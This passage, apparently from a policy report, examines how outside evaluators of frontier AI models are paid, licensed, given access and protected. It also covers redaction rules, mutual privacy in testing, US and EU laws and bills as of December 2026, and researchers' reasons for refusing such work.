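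*Frontier AI Auditing* considers other possible payers, including insurers, who have a reason to want accurate reports because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses are capped at the sum it has promised to pay, so it gains little from studying a catastrophe many times larger. The paper recommends no particular funding model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but it calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

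The paper also discusses limiting how much of an evaluator's income comes from any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If every client paid the same, an evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Few companies build frontier models, so the limit might have to be higher unless evaluators also did other kinds of work.

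Independent assignment would not satisfy a researcher whose main concern is publication. Under Kalkar's plan, the public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymized findings pooled from many evaluations. METR and Transluce have negotiated the right to publish more than that. An academic who needs to write papers might prefer their terms, even though the developer chose those two evaluators.

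### Standard contracts and short lists of redactions

Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to impose worse conditions on weaker evaluators, or to keep looking until an evaluator accepts them. Evaluators can also commit to their own terms in advance. SecureBio, which tests whether models create biological risks, has published principles that go beyond AEF-1 and says it follows them in every assessment.

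For embedded work, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, keep editorial control, and tell readers whether any cuts affected the conclusions. They also recommend that evaluators keep their legal rights as whistleblowers. These recommendations draw on the two embedded assessments that had taken place by September 2026, when the paper appeared, and on inspections in industries such as banking and nuclear power.

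Most people who propose standard terms want the contract to list the grounds for redaction, but even a short list can allow broad redactions. Dario Amodei's list would let Anthropic remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, though not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Almost anything inside an AI company could be commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has no list and asks for reports to include a lot of technical detail, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

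*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, is stricter. The text published by Representative Lori Trahan's office would let a developer redact an auditor's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with the law. The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worrying because it presumably covers systems like the one at Anthropic in which METR found a weakness. But the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction in the published version and send an unredacted copy to an official at the Department of Commerce. Redacting for any other reason would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Evaluators working at OpenAI have no comparable protection, because their disputes over redactions go to the company and its parent foundation.

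Even an excellent standard contract helps only the evaluators whom a developer invites to sign it.

### Licences for evaluators

Under a licensing system, a public body decides which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, an applicant would have to show that it had the right expertise and managed its conflicts of interest. Its staff would take proficiency tests, sometimes without knowing which cases were tests, an approach borrowed from forensic laboratories. The licensing body would recheck a random sample of the organisation's evaluations and could withdraw its licence.

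If the law also required developers to use a licensed organisation, they would find it harder to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. But the licence would have to be hard to get and easy to lose, and nobody yet knows how to set the standard. Kalkar and colleagues admit that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist. They suggest starting with what a licensing body can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and adding requirements as the methods improve. Readers could therefore infer from an early licence that an organisation was well run, but not that its tests worked.

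There are also few candidates. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Many of these staff share an outlook with developers' employees, and a licence based on today's idea of expertise could entrench it. Kalkar and colleagues are particularly concerned that legislators have designed these schemes around catastrophes. Licensed organisations might have no work for a researcher who studies discrimination in hiring software.

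### A right to see the records

The FRONTIER Act would entitle an auditor to timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, but it could not simply narrow the audit's scope halfway through, as Apollo's head of research accuses OpenAI of doing.

This right would belong to the auditor the developer hired. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for platforms' data on their own initiative, though the process is slow. None of the American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues describe would give academics a similar right to examine AI models.

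Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitrator whose decision is final and binding. They also want evaluators to be able to return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", which is sensible because a company could not then get a clean report by withholding its records.

A right of access is little use if the organisation under examination doesn't hold the records. Michigan's auditors ran into this problem when they examined an algorithm used by the state's unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside developer for its data and failed to give the auditors credible, complete and timely answers. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot would have the same difficulty explaining how the developer trained it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make developers share such information with anyone officially evaluating a customer's system.

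### Protection from lawsuits

Charnock and colleagues recommend putting a safe harbour clause in every access agreement, but legislators could offer wider protection. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would have made licensed verification organisations immune from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws.

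Immunity like this would remove the fear that one leak could bankrupt a small nonprofit. It would not protect a professor who tests a chatbot from her own account, because she would have no licence. It could also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an organisation that had carelessly approved it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a narrower safe harbour, which would protect evaluators only if they followed established good practice and would ensure that victims could still hold someone liable.

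No safe harbour can make a developer invite a critic back, and for most evaluators losing access is a likelier punishment than a lawsuit.

### Testing while both sides keep their secrets

Evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions that lose their value if a developer trains its model on them. Critics could not rule out such training in the case of FrontierMath.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use sets to define the privacy problem between developers and evaluators. In slightly simplified notation, let P_D be the information a developer wants to keep private and R_E the information an evaluator needs from the developer. There is a problem if these sets overlap (P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). Let P_E be the information the evaluator wants to keep private and R_D the information the developer needs about the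 evaluator. The problem is mutual if these sets also overlap (P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅).

The model's weights are an obvious example of the first overlap. The second is less obvious, because a developer has no legitimate need for the test questions. But it needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and if it checks by monitoring the evaluator's activity, it will see the questions.

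Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is happening and keeps control of the model.

They discuss three possible solutions:

- **A neutral intermediary** sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary.
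- **Cryptography** can let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Researchers have used such proofs to protect a model during an audit, but in that work the developer can still see the audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method for proving that a developer is not recording an evaluator's questions.
- **Secure hardware** can run the model and the test together in a sealed part of a chip. One early demonstration had done this, but it could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

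The case for these methods therefore rests mostly on argument and one demonstration. Secrecy can also limit what evaluators find. After an early audit by ARC, the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach.

Secure hardware would have suited Epoch, which wanted to keep its problems secret while measuring how many a model could solve. It would have been little use to the investigators at OpenAI, who had to read transcripts, notice what was missing and ask follow-up questions. Even a test that reveals nothing to the developer does not settle who may publish the result.

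### Laws and bills as of December 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. The European Union and several American states have gone further, as the table shows. The state entries come from Kalkar and colleagues, who checked them in October.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In operation, voluntary | Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models |
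| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | The state will approve verification organisations, but no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Passed September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | The state will try out up to five verification organisations |
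| Virginia HB 797 | Passed April 2026 | A state commission will study whether such organisations would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Verification organisations could apply for a voluntary licence |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Introduced July 2026 | Large developers would need yearly audits, and the largest would also need a licensed verification organisation |

A developer that signs and follows the European code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Signatories also have to use outside evaluators only if they can find qualified ones. If enough good researchers refused to take part, a developer might be able to say that it had looked and found nobody.

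Under Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes can use the result to support its case in civil lawsuits. This may persuade more companies to take part, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable and so increases the pressure on whoever delivers it.

The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious of the American measures. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a large developer as one that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The largest category starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. If a verification organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

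The bill would make auditors only partly independent of developers. An auditor's pay could not depend on its findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as in Illinois, so the auditor would still hope to be hired again. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether verification organisations were independent of the industry. The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits of catastrophic risk, and its sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

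LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill was still a proposal in October. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The developers' objections

Developers worry most about security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this concern in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops, and identified seven dangers, including model theft, stolen passwords and accidental leaks. They rated how serious each danger would be for six kinds of access and suggested precautions for developers and evaluators.

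Google, which has an interest in how dangerous outside access appears, supported the RUSI project, and people from frontier developers attended the workshops. Evaluators also took part, though, and the report argues that restrictions leave evaluators without information they need. The ratings are the experts' judgements, not counts of actual thefts. If a developer refuses a researcher access on security grounds, the ratings could still help her ask which danger it has in mind and which precaution would be enough.

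Charnock and colleagues point out that embedded evaluators may overhear conversations and learn how a company's engineers approach a problem. Such knowledge is hard to protect with passwords, and evaluators keep it when they leave. An evaluator's report can also end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a judge made the bank hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that invites evaluators may therefore create evidence against itself that a rival avoids by refusing them. This account of developers' fears comes from Charnock and colleagues, not from developers, but it suggests one reason a cautious company might prefer a law that binds everybody.

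The other objection is the cost of having staff vet evaluators, supervise them and answer their questions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* (2026) reports that officials from the European Commission's AI Office and outside experts also wrote in *Science* that evaluations should provide useful information without burdening developers excessively.

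The cost objection is reasonable for a start-up but much weaker for the companies the FRONTIER Act would cover, since a developer that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford an auditor. Missing a flaw can also be expensive. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though nobody knows whether an embedded evaluator would have prevented it.

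### Researchers who would still refuse

The physicists who pledged to refuse Star Wars money objected to the programme itself, so a better contract would not have changed their minds. A researcher can take the same view of frontier AI. No evaluator appears to have publicly rejected an access agreement on this ground, but the complaint about FrontierMath was similar, because it concerned mathematicians who might not want to help make AI more capable, whatever the terms.

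Better terms could make the work less acceptable to a researcher who wants companies to stop deploying frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists "more confident investment in and deployment of frontier AI" among the benefits of good audits. She would see that as a harm, and the more independent she is, the more confidence her report will give investors.

A researcher may also reject the question evaluators must answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would assess whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A researcher who believes no company may impose such a risk on people without their consent cannot accept this test, regardless of who pays her or what she is allowed to publish.

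Supporters of evaluation can argue that AI companies will build the models anyway, and that more flaws will go unnoticed without good evaluators. A researcher could agree and still refuse to help, just as many doctors will not assist at an execution even if their help would make the death less painful.

Some researchers who oppose the developers still support evaluating them. Yoshua Bengio, who urged researchers to leave the frontier companies in October, co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* in January. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check whether companies were keeping a promise to slow down. A researcher who objects to the race between the companies might gladly take that job, but one who thinks nobody should build these systems at any speed would turn it down.
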